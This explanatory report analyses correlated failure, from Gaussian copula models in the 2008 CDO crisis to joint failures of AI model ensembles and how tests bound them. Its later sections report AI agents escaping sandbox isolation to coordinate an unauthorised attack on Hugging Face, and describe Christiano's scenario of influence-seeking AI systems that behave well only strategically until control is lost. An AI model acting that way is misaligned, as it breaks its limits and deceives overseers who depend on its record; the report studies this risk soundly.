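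The one-factor Gaussian model reproduces the published results with a latent correlation r of 0.04, not 0.20. Because 0.04 is the square of 0.20, the simulation may have used 0.20 as the weight on the shared variable, √r, instead of as r itself. If r had been 0.20, the original mezzanine tranches would have taken a loss about 9.4% of the time and the senior ones about 1.3%. Coval and colleagues reproduce default rates from the rating agency Fitch that imply about 0.1% over five years for a AAA bond, so the senior tranches would have fallen far short of that rating. This strengthens their argument that such ratings required great confidence about the correlation.

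Banks often pooled subprime mortgages, which went to borrowers with weak credit, into mortgage-backed securities, divided these into tranches and then pooled the tranches into CDOs. The share of CDOs, by value, that contained other structured securities rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006. Unlike the simulated pools, the subprime pools were all exposed to American house prices.

### Ratings and outcomes

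In Fitch's historical data, 0.19% of AAA corporate bonds defaulted within ten years, as did 3.74% of BBB bonds and 48.52% of CCC bonds. The rating agencies used the same letters for bonds and tranches, so investors could reasonably expect a AAA tranche to be about as safe as a AAA bond. About 60% of all structured products were rated AAA, compared with fewer than 1% of corporate bonds.

According to Coval and colleagues, Moody's downgraded 14% of the AAA tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and similar debt during 2007 alone. Of the 30 AAA tranches in Merrill Lynch's 2007 CDOs of that kind, 27 fell to "junk", below investment grade. A market index tracked 20 BBB-rated securities backed by subprime mortgages made around the start of 2007. By August 2008 their average rating was CCC, and the index had fallen from a high of 98.35 to about 5 cents on the dollar.

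These figures do not directly measure defaults, because a downgrade is a revised forecast and a price can fall when frightened investors all sell at once. This difference mattered greatly to the insurer American International Group (AIG), which had sold protection against default on $78 billion of CDOs drawn from mortgages and other loans. Most of that protection covered "super-senior" tranches, which ranked above even the AAA ones. In its 2006 report, AIG called the likelihood of having to pay "remote, even in severe recessionary market scenarios". In March 2009, AIG's main regulator said that no super-senior tranche the company had insured had yet caused a credit loss.

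But by then the US government had rescued AIG. The company's contracts required it to hand over collateral when the insured tranches lost market value or its own credit rating fell, and by the end of September 2008 it had posted $31.5 billion on these CDOs alone. Donnelly and Embrechts report that AIG did not model the risk of these collateral calls until 2007. Even a perfect copula model of defaults would not have captured this risk, because it came from falling prices and a shortage of cash.

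### Did the formula cause the crisis?

In the *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) argued that banks had come to depend on Li's formula and ignored warnings about its limits, until markets behaved in ways its users had not expected. Donnelly and Embrechts agree that the Gaussian copula was too simple for the job, but they reject the idea that one formula caused the crisis.

Critics' main technical complaint is that the Gaussian copula has no tail dependence. A very large pool with the same rules as Coval and colleagues' simulation can show how much this matters for a senior tranche, which loses money if more than 24% of the loans default.

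| Model | Chance of a senior loss |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, p = 5%, r = 0.20 | 1.2% |
| Student t with 4 degrees of freedom, p = 5%, r = 0.20 | 4.5% |
| Gaussian, p = 5%, r = 0.41 | 4.3% |
| Gaussian, p = 10%, r = 0.20 | 7.3% |

At the same r, replacing the Gaussian copula with a t copula makes a senior loss nearly four times as likely, but it also makes any two loans default together more often. The third row is for a Gaussian model with r raised until pairs of loans default together as often as they do under the t copula, and almost all of the difference in senior losses disappears. The probability that more than 60% of the loans default is higher under this Gaussian model (0.21%) than under the t copula (0.15%).

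The missing tail dependence was therefore a serious flaw for anyone who took r from another source, such as the correlation between companies' share prices. Someone with good data on how often two loans default together could have corrected most of the error for this tranche without changing the copula. Doubling the default probability had a larger effect than either change.

A single correlation for all pairs was also unrealistic. Mortgages from the same region and year are likely to default together, and Coval and colleagues note that many pools contained such loans. Some tranches inside a CDO-squared might even be based on the same loans. Donnelly and Embrechts calculate that a CDO-squared built from 150 tranches, each based on 150 bonds, would require an analyst to model 22,500 bonds. The contracts for those tranches would run to about 22,500 pages.

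The most damaging assumption was probably that house prices would keep rising. Coval and colleagues quote an investor's account of a call with Fitch in March 2007. Fitch's staff said their model for subprime securities relied on borrowers' credit scores and on house prices rising by a few percent a year, as they had for 50 years. They said the model would "break down completely" if prices fell by 1% to 2% a year for a long time, and that the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

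Subprime lending had grown from $96.8 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so there were few records of how these borrowers behaved in a downturn. In *Actuaries slam mortgage risk models*, David Ingram of the reinsurance broker Willis Re says that the idea of issuing and securitising such mortgages "was tried once and it failed out of the box". A different copula would not have made up for the missing data. A Student t model that used default rates from years of rising house prices would also have underestimated the losses.

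The loans were also getting worse. Lenders could sell their loans and avoid the losses, so they had less reason to check borrowers. More loans went to people who provided little or no proof of income, and more borrowers owed nearly the full value of their homes. When many owners defaulted, forced sales reduced the amount that lenders recovered. The rating agencies had a conflict of interest because the issuers of the securities paid for the ratings.

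### Known flaws, and two kinds of user

The copula's weaknesses were publicly known before 2007. Sibuya's proof about tail dependence dated from 1960, and Embrechts was warning risk managers about the problem by 1999. By May 2005, many hedge funds had insured others against losses on junior tranches and used the model to hedge with middle tranches. That month, the rating agencies unexpectedly downgraded Ford and General Motors on the same day. The middle tranches moved in the opposite direction from what the funds expected, so the hedges added to their losses. The *Wall Street Journal* covered the episode and the model's limits on its front page.

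MacKenzie and Spears found similar doubts among the people who built and used the models. They interviewed eight modellers before the crisis. Five gave an opinion on the Gaussian copula, and four of them were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. Modellers kept using it partly because everyone else did. A trader's bonus could reflect a deal's expected future profit, but only if the bank's accountants accepted the model behind the estimate. Risk controllers also checked hedges with the standard model, so a trader who used a different one might appear reckless.

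The rating agencies used the Gaussian copula differently from the banks. A bank had to recalculate its hedges every day, so its modellers wanted fast one-factor versions and cared about when each default would happen. An agency rated a CDO once and could wait a few minutes for a simulation. Standard & Poor's did not adopt a model that included default times, as Li's did, until December 2005. Fitch kept its one-period model and ran it again for each year. MacKenzie and Spears associate the central mechanism of the crisis with the agencies' simpler uses of the copula, not with the banks' more sophisticated ones.

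Li's paper therefore does little to explain the AAA ratings, although the wider family of Gaussian copula models did contribute to them. These models gave the agencies a quick, widely accepted way to declare a senior tranche almost free of risk, even when the data could not support such a precise claim. But some buyers used no model. Donnelly and Embrechts cite a study of eleven large financial firms, few of which had used valuation models for their super-senior tranches linked to subprime mortgages before the third quarter of 2007.

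Even an accurate default rate would not have shown when the senior tranches would fail. A company can go bankrupt in a good year because of its own mistakes, but a senior tranche of a large pool fails mostly when the whole economy is in trouble. In another paper, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008) compare such tranches to catastrophe bonds for the economy and find that the tranches paid investors far less than alternatives with similar risks.

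### What carries over to AI systems

A set of AI backups resembles a senior tranche, and an organisation that combines several panels of AI models can make the CDO-squared mistake. Suppose three panels each have three models and decide by majority vote, with p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3. A panel then fails whenever a middle tranche would, so all three panels are wrong together as often as the new senior tranche defaults in the CDO-squared example. This happens 0.04% of the time if the panels are unrelated, and 2.2% of the time if all nine models share the same conditions.

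Credit analysts had two kinds of evidence that people who study AI failures lack. They could infer the correlation investors expected from market prices, although different tranches implied different correlations. No comparable market gives daily prices for the chance that several AI models fail together. Fitch could also estimate ten-year default rates for ordinary corporate bonds. AI models have a much shorter record of joint failure, and developers often replace them within months, so in this respect they are more like subprime mortgages in 2006 than corporate bonds.

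AI developers can run many models on the same difficult cases before anyone relies on the models. Mortgage lenders had no equivalent test, because they could not make house prices fall to find out which borrowers would default.

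## Why does correlation rise under stress, and when does it only seem to?

Correlation rises under stress when a shared condition starts to vary more widely, when every system enters a state in which failure is much more likely, or when one failure causes others. It can also seem to rise when the link between the systems has not changed, because selecting turbulent periods changes the sample and therefore the measured correlation. There is good evidence from stock markets that dependence is really stronger when prices fall. For AI systems, the evidence includes a few incidents, but much of the rest is argument by analogy.

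### How picking turbulent periods raises a correlation

Suppose that two quantities X and Y, such as the daily changes in two exchange rates, follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. An analyst looks at X, keeps only a set of days A, and calculates the correlation again. Boyer, Gibson and Loretan (1997), in *Pitfalls in Tests for Changes in Correlations*, prove that the new correlation is

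r_A = r / √(r² + (1 − r²) · Var(X)/Var(X|A)),

where Var(X) is the variance of X over all days and Var(X|A) is its variance over the selected days. If r is 0.5 and X has four times its usual variance on the selected days, r_A is 0.76.

Y can be split into a part that follows X and a part that is independent of X. With r = 0.5, the first part makes up 25% of Y's variance. On the selected days, the first part has four times its usual variance and the second is unchanged, so the first makes up 57%. The correlation is the square root of that share, so it rises from 0.5 to about 0.76, even though Y responds to X exactly as it did before.

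The measured correlation depends on how the analyst selects the days. For r = 0.5, Boyer and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.77 on the 10% of days when X is most extreme in either direction, and 0.42 on the other 90%. Selection alone produces this gap, which an analyst could mistake for a correlation that nearly doubles in a crisis. On the 10% of days when X is lowest, the correlation is only 0.23, because those days are all at one end of the range and X varies little among them.

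Boyer and colleagues then found a correlation of 0.50 between daily changes in the German and Japanese exchange rates against the dollar from 1991 to 1998. The correlation was 0.73 on the 10% of days when the German rate moved most and 0.39 on the rest, but a normal distribution with a constant correlation could easily produce both figures. They do not rule out real changes in correlation, but they advise first estimating a model that allows for separate calm and turbulent regimes, and only then testing whether the correlations differ.

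### The Hong Kong crash of 1997

In October 1997 the Hong Kong stock market crashed, and markets on several continents moved with it. Economists usually tested for contagion by checking whether correlations between markets rose significantly after a shock. Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, applied this test to Hong Kong and 27 other markets. They compared the month after the crash began with the whole period since January 1996.

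Without any correction, Hong Kong's correlation with 15 of the 27 markets rose significantly. Its correlation with Belgium, for example, was 0.14 before the crash and 0.71 in the month after it. But Hong Kong's own returns also varied far more in that month. Forbes and Rigobon's figures imply a variance about 6.5 times the average for the whole period. They therefore reversed the formula to recover the underlying correlation:

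r = r_A / √(1 + δ(1 − r_A²)),

where δ is the proportional increase in variance, or about 5.5 in this case. After the correction, only Italy's correlation with Hong Kong rose significantly. The average correlation in the month of the crash fell from 0.53 to 0.32, compared with a corrected average of 0.22 in the calmer months. Forbes and Rigobon conclude that the markets had been closely linked all along.

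The title of their paper claims more than these results support. A month has few trading days, so only a very large increase could be statistically significant. South Korea's corrected correlation with Hong Kong was 0.38 in the month of the crash and 0.17 over the whole period, yet even this difference was not statistically significant. The correction also assumes that the other markets had no effect on Hong Kong and that no unmeasured shock hit them all.

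The correction also assumes that all of Hong Kong's extra volatility was of a kind that normally spreads abroad. If some of it came from purely local events, the correction is too large. Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia, in *Some Contagion, Some Interdependence*, allow for local shocks of a size they consider plausible, and find contagion from Hong Kong to 5 of 17 countries.

### Selected records of failures

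The same problem can arise with AI systems. Suppose two systems each fail on 10% of ordinary questions, and the correlation between their failures is ρ = 0.3. A tester adds more of the questions that the first system gets wrong, until it fails on half of the test. The measured ρ rises to 0.36, even though the second system still fails 37% of the time when the first fails and 7% of the time when it does not, as it did on ordinary questions.

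Selection can also hide a correlation or reverse its sign. An incident database usually includes only occasions when something went wrong. If two systems fail independently, each on 10% of occasions, and the database records every occasion when at least one of them failed, ρ within the database is −0.9. The systems seem almost never to fail together because the database leaves out the 81% of occasions when both worked.

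### Markets that fall together

Longin and Solnik (2000), in *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, dealt with the selection problem by calculating the correlation that the same selection would produce in normally distributed returns with a constant overall correlation. They used 456 monthly returns for five large stock markets, from 1959 to 1996, and selected the months in which the American market and one other both fell, or both rose, by more than some threshold. If the returns were normal, the correlation within these months should weaken as the threshold increases.

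The table shows their estimates for the United States and Britain, whose overall correlation was 0.52.

| Both markets move by more than | Expected if returns are normal | Both fall | Both rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 5% | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.19 |

The correlation between markets during large rises was close to what the normal distribution predicts, but during large falls it was not. Selecting for large moves cannot explain this difference, because it should have lowered the correlation in both directions. Longin and Solnik conclude that correlation depends on whether markets are falling, not on how volatile they are.

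The bottom row depends on little data because the British market fell by more than 10% in a month only 19 times. However, the American market's correlations with the French, German and Japanese markets followed a similar pattern. With thresholds chosen to make the best use of the data, the average correlation across the four pairs was 0.51 for falls and 0.12 for rises, and the difference was significant for every pair except the United States and Japan. In *Increased Correlation in Bear Markets*, Campbell, Koedijk and Kofman used a different estimator, designed to avoid the selection bias, and also found higher correlations among extreme returns.

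A similar asymmetry exists within one country. In *Asymmetric Correlations of Equity Portfolios*, Ang and Chen compared portfolios of American shares with the American market. When both fell, their correlation was on average 11.6% higher than a normal distribution implies, but when both rose, it was statistically indistinguishable from what that distribution implies. The asymmetry was greater for shares that usually respond less to the market, and it was significant in defensive sectors such as utilities. Investors often buy such shares for protection in a downturn, but may get less protection than the shares' ordinary behaviour suggests.

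This evidence shows that the dependence between shares is lopsided, but not necessarily that it changes over time. A fixed Clayton copula, which links low values more closely than high ones, would also give higher correlations in joint falls. Markets might instead switch between regimes with different correlations. Ang and Chen found that regime-switching models reproduced the asymmetry best, although none reproduced all of it. The difference matters for monitoring because people have time to notice and respond to a regime that lasts for months, whereas a fixed copula gives no warning.

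### A common factor that swings more widely

In the one-factor Gaussian model, each system's score is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own. Suppose that in ordinary conditions the shared part has a variance of 0.2 and each system's own part has 0.8, so the correlation between any two scores is 0.2. If the standard deviation of the shared part triples and the systems' own parts don't change, the shared variance rises ninefold to 1.8 and the correlation rises to 1.8/2.6, or 0.69. By Kish's formula, the average score of ten systems is worth 3.6 independent scores in ordinary conditions but only 1.4 under stress.

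The effect on failures is even greater. If the threshold is low enough that each system fails 1% of the time in ordinary conditions, two systems both fail about 0.034% of the time. Under stress, each fails 7.5% of the time and both fail 3.2% of the time. Stress therefore makes a given system about 7.5 times as likely to fail, and makes a joint failure more than ninety times as likely.

The arithmetic is similar to that of the artefact, because each system responds to the shared part just as it did before. But here outside conditions have changed, and the loss of protection is real. Forbes and Rigobon corrected the correlations to test whether the links between markets had grown stronger. An investor who held shares in Hong Kong and Australia in October 1997 was still exposed to the uncorrected correlation of 0.87, and knowing that the underlying correlation was 0.56 would not have reduced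 that exposure.

### A change of regime

In the next example, failures are uncorrelated in both calm and stressed conditions. On 99% of occasions, conditions are calm, and five systems each fail independently with probability 1%. On the other 1%, conditions are stressed, and each system fails with probability 50%, still independently of the others. Across all occasions, each system's failure probability p is 1.49%, and the failure correlation ρ is 0.16. All five systems fail together on 0.03% of occasions, about 400,000 times as often as five independent systems with the same p.

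Records from calm periods show no correlation and would lead an analyst to expect all five systems to fail together once in ten billion occasions, when the true figure is about one in 3,200. How long it takes to discover the mistake depends on how the stressed occasions are spread out. If they are scattered at random, a few hundred occasions will probably include some. If they come as one spell of about five weeks every ten years, a year-long test has roughly a nine in ten chance of missing it.

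Failures are also evidence of which regime the systems are in. When a given system fails, the chance that conditions are stressed rises from 1% to 34%. If a second given system fails on the same occasion, it rises to 96%. An operator who sees two supposedly independent systems fail together should therefore not count on the other three.

This example also shows that correlation can rise because systems improve. Suppose developers cut the failure probability in calm conditions from 1% to 0.1% and change nothing else. Each system's overall failure probability falls from 1.49% to 0.6%, but ρ rises from 0.16 to 0.41 because a larger share of the remaining failures occur under stress. The chance that all five fail stays at 0.03%, since almost none of it came from calm conditions. The systems are therefore no more dangerous than before despite the higher correlation, but failing less often has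 not made them better backups.

### Vasicek's stressed failure rate

The one-factor Gaussian model has no separate regimes, only a shared variable that is sometimes very low. Vasicek's formula for a large pool of loans, which gives the chance that more than a certain share of them default, also works in reverse. It then gives the failure probability in the worst conditions that occur with some chosen frequency. For the worst condition in a thousand, it is

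Q = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + √r · Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − r)).

If each system fails with probability p = 1% on average and the latent correlation r is 0.2, each system's failure probability under stress is 14.6%. Two given systems then both fail 2.1% of the time, about sixty times their average joint failure rate over all conditions.

The formula produces this increase without any rise in r, and the systems still fail independently once the condition is fixed. Its accuracy depends on the estimates of p and r. If r is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the failure probability under stress is about 32%. An analyst who had only the calm records from the regime example would estimate p at 1% and r at zero, so the formula would give a failure probability under stress of 1%, when the true value is 50%.

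### One failure that causes others

Forbes and Rigobon list several ways a crisis can spread between countries. A devaluation in one country makes its exports cheaper, which hurts its competitors. Investors who lose money in one market may have to sell shares in another to raise cash. A crisis may also remind investors of earlier ones and lead them to expect defaults elsewhere. Countries trade with each other in good times too, but forced sales and fear arise mainly in a crisis, so they can link markets more closely than before.

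Failures of online services can become more correlated when the services run short of spare capacity. Suppose that two services each develop a fault in 1% of hours, independently, and that users of a failed service move to the other. At night each service can handle all the users, so the correlation ρ between their failures is zero. At busy times, a service that takes on the other's users fails 30% of the time. Each service then fails in about 1.3% of busy hours, but both fail in 0.6% of them, compared with 0.01% at night, and ρ is 0.46. Testing the services only at night would not reveal this correlation.

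### Overlapping outages of AI services

Outages like those of November 2025 and September 2026, which affected ChatGPT and Claude at the same time, attract news coverage because they overlap, so they are a selected sample. How surprising such an overlap is depends on how often each service fails. If three services each have an outage on 3% of days, independently, at least two will have one on the same day about once a year, but all three only about once a century. If minor incidents count and each service has one on 10% of days, all three will have one on the same day about once every three years. To show that outages become more correlated under stress, a researcher would need to compare complete outage records from busy and quiet periods.

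### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

The best-documented case of AI agents acting together involves a single developer's agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day attack that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

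Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in a summary with the same title that there were about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 agents took part in the attack.

The number of participants does not show that the agents influenced one another. In a single episode, 700 of 1,200 agents might take part because each independently had a 58% chance of doing so. The messages are much better evidence, because they show agents in separate sandboxes working on a common plan. Testing one agent at a time could not have measured this link between agents, and a calculation that treated them as isolated would have left it out.

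The incident therefore shows that isolation can fail and that many agents can then act together. It does not show how agents from different developers would behave. It also does not show that stress made the agents' behaviour more correlated, since that would require a comparison with similar agents in ordinary conditions.

### AI investors and banks

Research on AI systems in finance failing together under stress consists mostly of theoretical models so far. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model a market in which AI-driven investors make partly the same error when they estimate an asset's value. Their trades move the price, and AI systems later learn from that price, which reinforces the shared error. If each round passes on a fraction k of the previous round's effect, the total effect is 1/(1 − k) times the original one.

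Meng and Chen estimate k at between 0.15 and 0.35, based partly on American institutions' reports of their shareholdings from 2013 to 2024. With k in that range, extreme losses simulated in their model are 18% to 54% larger. When the model has no feedback from prices, shared errors make prices more volatile but do not multiply extreme losses.

The model predicts that AI investors' errors are as alike in stressed markets as in calm ones. In the shareholding data, the spread of returns among AI-driven institutions was 1.08 times as large under stress as in calm periods, which is not a significant change. Among human-driven institutions it was 1.41 times as large. Meng and Chen caution that quarterly data with few crises make this a weak test.

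The correlation between the AI investors' returns can rise even if the spread between them stays constant. This happens when all the returns start to swing more widely together, as in the common-factor example.

*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) describes American banks as becoming "algorithmically coupled". The study counts a bank as an adopter if it mentions generative AI in its official filings, and finds that banks tend to be more profitable when others of similar size have adopted it. Kikuchi infers that a technical fault in a widely used model could hit many banks at once. That may be true, but a link between profits is not evidence that banks would fail together, and banks could learn from one another's success without using the same model.

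### Unfamiliar conditions and cascading failure

Correlation may also rise when inputs are unlike those in the models' training data. Gradient Institute argues that an unusual case or a new kind of situation could make all the agents in a system fail at once, because models with similar training have similar gaps. It recommends treating unanimous agreement in ambiguous or novel situations as a possible warning sign. It offers no measurements of how correlation changes as inputs become less familiar.

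Correlation between models could rise or fall under stress. Training on similar data pushes models towards the same answers to familiar questions, but it need not lead them to the same mistakes on unfamiliar ones. They might all give different wrong answers, and their disagreement would alert a reviewer. The earlier comparison of ordinary tests with edge cases in AI-written code gave little evidence that correlation was stronger on the edge cases, although an edge case such as an input of the maximum size is only a mild form of stress.

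But joint failure can become much more common under stress even if the correlation there is zero. In the regime example, each of the five systems fails half the time in stressed conditions, so all five fail together 3% of the time even though they fail independently. To judge whether a set of models will stay reliable in unfamiliar conditions, a developer should therefore measure how often each model fails there, as well as how correlated their failures are.

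*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a more extreme possibility, a "correlated automation failure". He argues that machine learning might produce systems that seek influence and would behave well as long as this served their purposes. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster might then make a few automated systems fail. This would create stranger conditions for the rest, and more would fail, until people could no longer regain control.

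The scenario combines a change of regime with failures that spread. It also adds a cause that loans and valves do not have. AI systems that had behaved well for strategic reasons might all stop when good behavior no longer benefited them. They would not need to communicate, since the same change in circumstances would give each of them the same reason to stop.

Christiano's argument is a thought experiment and gives no probability that can be checked against data. OpenAI's agents cooperated without permission, which makes one part of the scenario more plausible, but the attack did not set off a wider collapse of automated systems. A long record of good behaviour in ordinary conditions is only weak evidence against the scenario, because systems that behave well for strategic reasons would produce the same record as trustworthy ones.

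## What can tests show about the chance of joint failure?

Tests can put an upper limit on the chance of joint failure without a statistical model of how the systems depend on one another. But the limit is never lower than about three divided by the number of trials. A test of 330 questions can show that a set of systems fails together less than 1% of the time, but showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The answer key also has to be right. In Chen's study of 67 language models, every model seemed to fail on the same 17 mathematics questions, but all 17 cases were evaluation errors.

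### Counting joint failures

Suppose a set of systems fails together with unknown probability q, and a tester runs all of them on N cases drawn independently from the population. The chance of seeing no joint failure is (1 − q)ᴺ, which is about 5% when q is 3/N. A tester who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that q is below 3/N.

If joint failures occur during testing, the tester needs more trials to support the same claim. The table lists how many trials are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the joint failure rate is below one in 10,000.

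| Joint failures seen | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

The tester has to choose the number of trials in advance. Someone who plans 30,000 trials, sees one joint failure and then extends the test to 47,000 has had two chances to pass, so the real confidence is below 95%.

Statisticians usually report a range instead of a single limit. The Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, comes directly from the binomial distribution. If a test finds K joint failures, the upper end of the 95% interval is the rate at which K or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the rate at which K or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. With no failures, the upper end is about 3.7/N instead of 3/N, because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. The simpler textbook interval, based on the normal distribution,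 would run from zero to zero when there are no failures, which would wrongly rule out joint failure.

Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, a rate of 5.1% with an exact confidence interval of 3.8% to 6.7%. On the 334 items with the clearest labels, they were all wrong on five, a rate of 1.5% with an interval of 0.5% to 3.5%. The upper end of this second interval is seven times the lower end, which is typical of a rate based on only a few events.

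Adding systems makes a claim of independence harder to check. If five systems each fail one time in ten and are independent, they will all fail together once in 100,000 trials on average. Confirming that the actual rate is about that low takes 300,000 trials. For ten systems, it takes 30 billion, because each added system makes the predicted rate ten times lower and the number of trials needed ten times higher.

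A tester can find every joint failure with far fewer runs by running the second system only on the cases where the first fails, the third only where the first two fail, and so on. But the tester still needs a correct answer for every case, and measures each later system's failure rate only on cases where all the earlier systems failed.

### When the trials are correlated

The 3/N rule assumes that the trials are independent, not that the systems are. Suppose a test has 30,000 questions, written as 100 variants of each of 300 templates. If the systems fail together on either all the variants of a template or none of them, the test counts as only 300 trials, and seeing no joint failures shows only that the joint failure rate is below 1%.

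Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study this problem for a single piece of software. Their model has two unknowns: the chance x that any given run fails, and the chance λ that a run fails when the previous run did. (This λ is not tail dependence.) The correlation between successive runs is (λ − x)/(1 − x), the same formula that links ρ to the conditional failure probability c, but here it applies to two runs of one system. The chance of n successes in a row is

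(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

If trials are independent, λ equals x and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 1, the formula gives 1 − x for any number of trials, so a million successes are no better evidence than one. If λ is 0.9, failures come in streaks of ten on average, and it takes about 300,000 trials instead of 30,000 to show that x is below one in 10,000. The same calculation applies if "failure" means that several systems fail at once.

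Testers seldom know λ, so Salako and Zhao ask how confident someone can be after testing if they began with only a few rough beliefs. They consider every set of detailed beliefs consistent with the rough ones and report the lowest confidence any of them would justify.

In one example, an assessor is 75% confident before testing that the software fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. Each success adds confidence if the assessor is sure that the trials are independent. But if the assessor has some doubt about independence, confidence rises to a peak and then falls, even though the software never fails. Even software that fails only once in 100,000 demands should fail at some point over enough trials, so an unbroken run of successes starts to look more like a sign that something is wrong with the test. Salako and Zhao suggest that the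 test cases might be too easy to be representative, or that the checks on results might miss some failures.

The result is different for software simple enough that it might have no faults, because perfect software could produce an endless run of successes. If the assessor is 70% confident that the software is perfect and sees a 10% chance that the trials are positively correlated, confidence levels off at about 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%, however many more tests of the same kind succeed. For self-driving cars, which nobody expects to be perfect, Salako and Zhao found that a few isolated failures followed by a long run of successes can justify more confidence than no failures, because the isolated failures are evidence that the trials are not strongly correlated.

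We should expect large AI models to have some faults, so the lesson from self-driving cars applies to them more closely. If several models never fail together in a test, the result is more convincing when the testers have checked that the test can detect joint failures, for example by adding some cases known to defeat all the models.

### The study of 67 models

Chen published the study in June 2026. The 67 models came from 21 providers and ranged from expensive systems such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models that cost a thousandth as much to use. Chen wanted to know how much an organisation could gain by combining models, for example by having them vote or by using a router, a program that sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly.

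Chen began with a limit on methods that choose one answer from a pool of models. Such a method must be wrong whenever every model is wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed one minus the rate at which this happens (the all-wrong rate). Its accuracy can therefore exceed the best single model's by at most that model's error rate minus the all-wrong rate.

The June paper's main finding, described earlier, was that all 67 AI models got the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 questions wrong (5.2%). A one-factor Gaussian model matched the data for two AI models, but the measured rate at which all 67 failed together was about 2.5 times the Gaussian model's prediction.

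This finding was wrong. In September 2026, Chen corrected it on the study's project page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026). An audit had traced all 17 cases to the evaluation. Sixteen were grading errors. For example, the grading program accepted no model's response as a match for the reference answers "x=5" and "864 inches²". In the remaining case, an answer had been cut off. The corrected number of questions that all 67 models got wrong is zero.

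The audit also changed the counts on other tests.

| Test | All-wrong questions, June (withdrawn) | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| MATH-Hard | 13 of 298 | 0 |
| Competition programming | 5 of 63 | 0 |
| GPQA science questions, without options | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

Some programming problems have several correct outputs, and the count fell to zero once Chen used checkers that accept any correct output. Most of the ten science questions could not be answered without their options, for example because they asked which of the listed statements was true. Before collecting new answers, Chen therefore set a rule to exclude such questions, which left 54. The only joint failure left in the table is on MMLU-Pro, and independent raters judged that question ambiguous.

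The faults probably affected many more than 17 of the mathematics questions. In June, the best model scored 83.6% on MATH-500, and after the audit the best score was 98.8%, a difference of about 50 questions. At least one other model must have been marked right on most of those, so they were not in the all-wrong count. But they would still have raised the pairwise correlations, so the June correlations are unreliable too.

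### What survives the correction

The limit on voting and routing follows from logic, so the correction does not affect it. But the limit applies only to methods that return an answer one of the models gave. Chen lists debate among these methods, yet models in a debate may reach an answer that none of them gave at the start. A model that writes a new answer after reading the other models' answers can also be right when they were all wrong.

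The proof that pairwise correlations do not determine the all-wrong rate also stands, as do the simulations comparing a Clayton copula with a common shock. None of these depends on the grading of the mathematics questions.

The measured rates are invalid, and so are the conclusions that Chen drew from them. This study no longer provides evidence that language models fail together more often than a Gaussian model predicts. The earlier comparison, in which neither a Gaussian nor a Clayton copula could account for a 5.2% all-wrong rate, is now irrelevant because the models never failed together at that rate. Random guessing can still hide joint failures on multiple-choice tests, but the study no longer shows that removing the options uncovers any. The June paper still presents the old rates as results.

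The corrected figures lead to almost the opposite advice. If the all-wrong rate is close to zero, a perfect router could be right nearly every time, and the difficulty is knowing which model to trust on each question. The best single model is already right 98.8% of the time on MATH-500, and Chen calculates that a perfect router would add only about 1.2 percentage points. The data are consistent with a gain of up to 4.8 points, partly because the best of 67 models on a single test may have been somewhat lucky.

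With no joint failures in 330 questions, the true rate on similar questions could still be as high as 0.9%. For the 54 science questions, it could be as high as 5.4%. The science result also depends on the grading rule. If an answer counts as right only when all five judging models accept it, every model failed on four of the 54 questions.

An operator who uses three models has to count the joint failures of those three, and cannot rely on a count for all 67 models tested. Even if at least one of the 67 answered each question correctly, the operator's three may all have failed on some questions.

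### Why every joint failure has to be read

A wrong answer key acts as a common shock. Suppose ten models each fail independently on 5% of questions, and 5% of questions have keys that mark every answer wrong. Any two models will then appear to have a failure correlation ρ of about 0.49. All ten will appear to fail together on 5% of questions, although the true rate is about one in ten trillion.

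This is why the gap in the June results grew with the number of models. Chen had correctly identified the statistical pattern of a common shock, but could not tell from it that the shock came from the grading.

Confidence intervals don't protect against this, because they account for chance in which questions the tester drew but assume that the marks are right. The exact interval around the June count ran from 3.0% to 8.1%, which excludes the corrected rate of zero.

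Such faults are common. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes three kinds: ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and improper grading. Grading faults take the most work to find, because a reviewer has to read the models' answers as well as the question and its key. Stanford AI Lab's summary of this work reports that up to 5% of the school mathematics questions in GSM8K are flawed. After the researchers corrected for these flaws, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest place to second-highest.

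Joint failures are rare enough that a person can read all of them. Checking 17 questions would take an afternoon, while checking all 67 models' answers to 330 questions would mean reading 22,110 answers. For larger tests, software can do the first check. OpenAI's *Separating Signal from Noise* describes this approach for SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which models add features to real software projects. An automated pipeline reviewed the models' attempts and the records of their failures to flag tasks that might be faulty.

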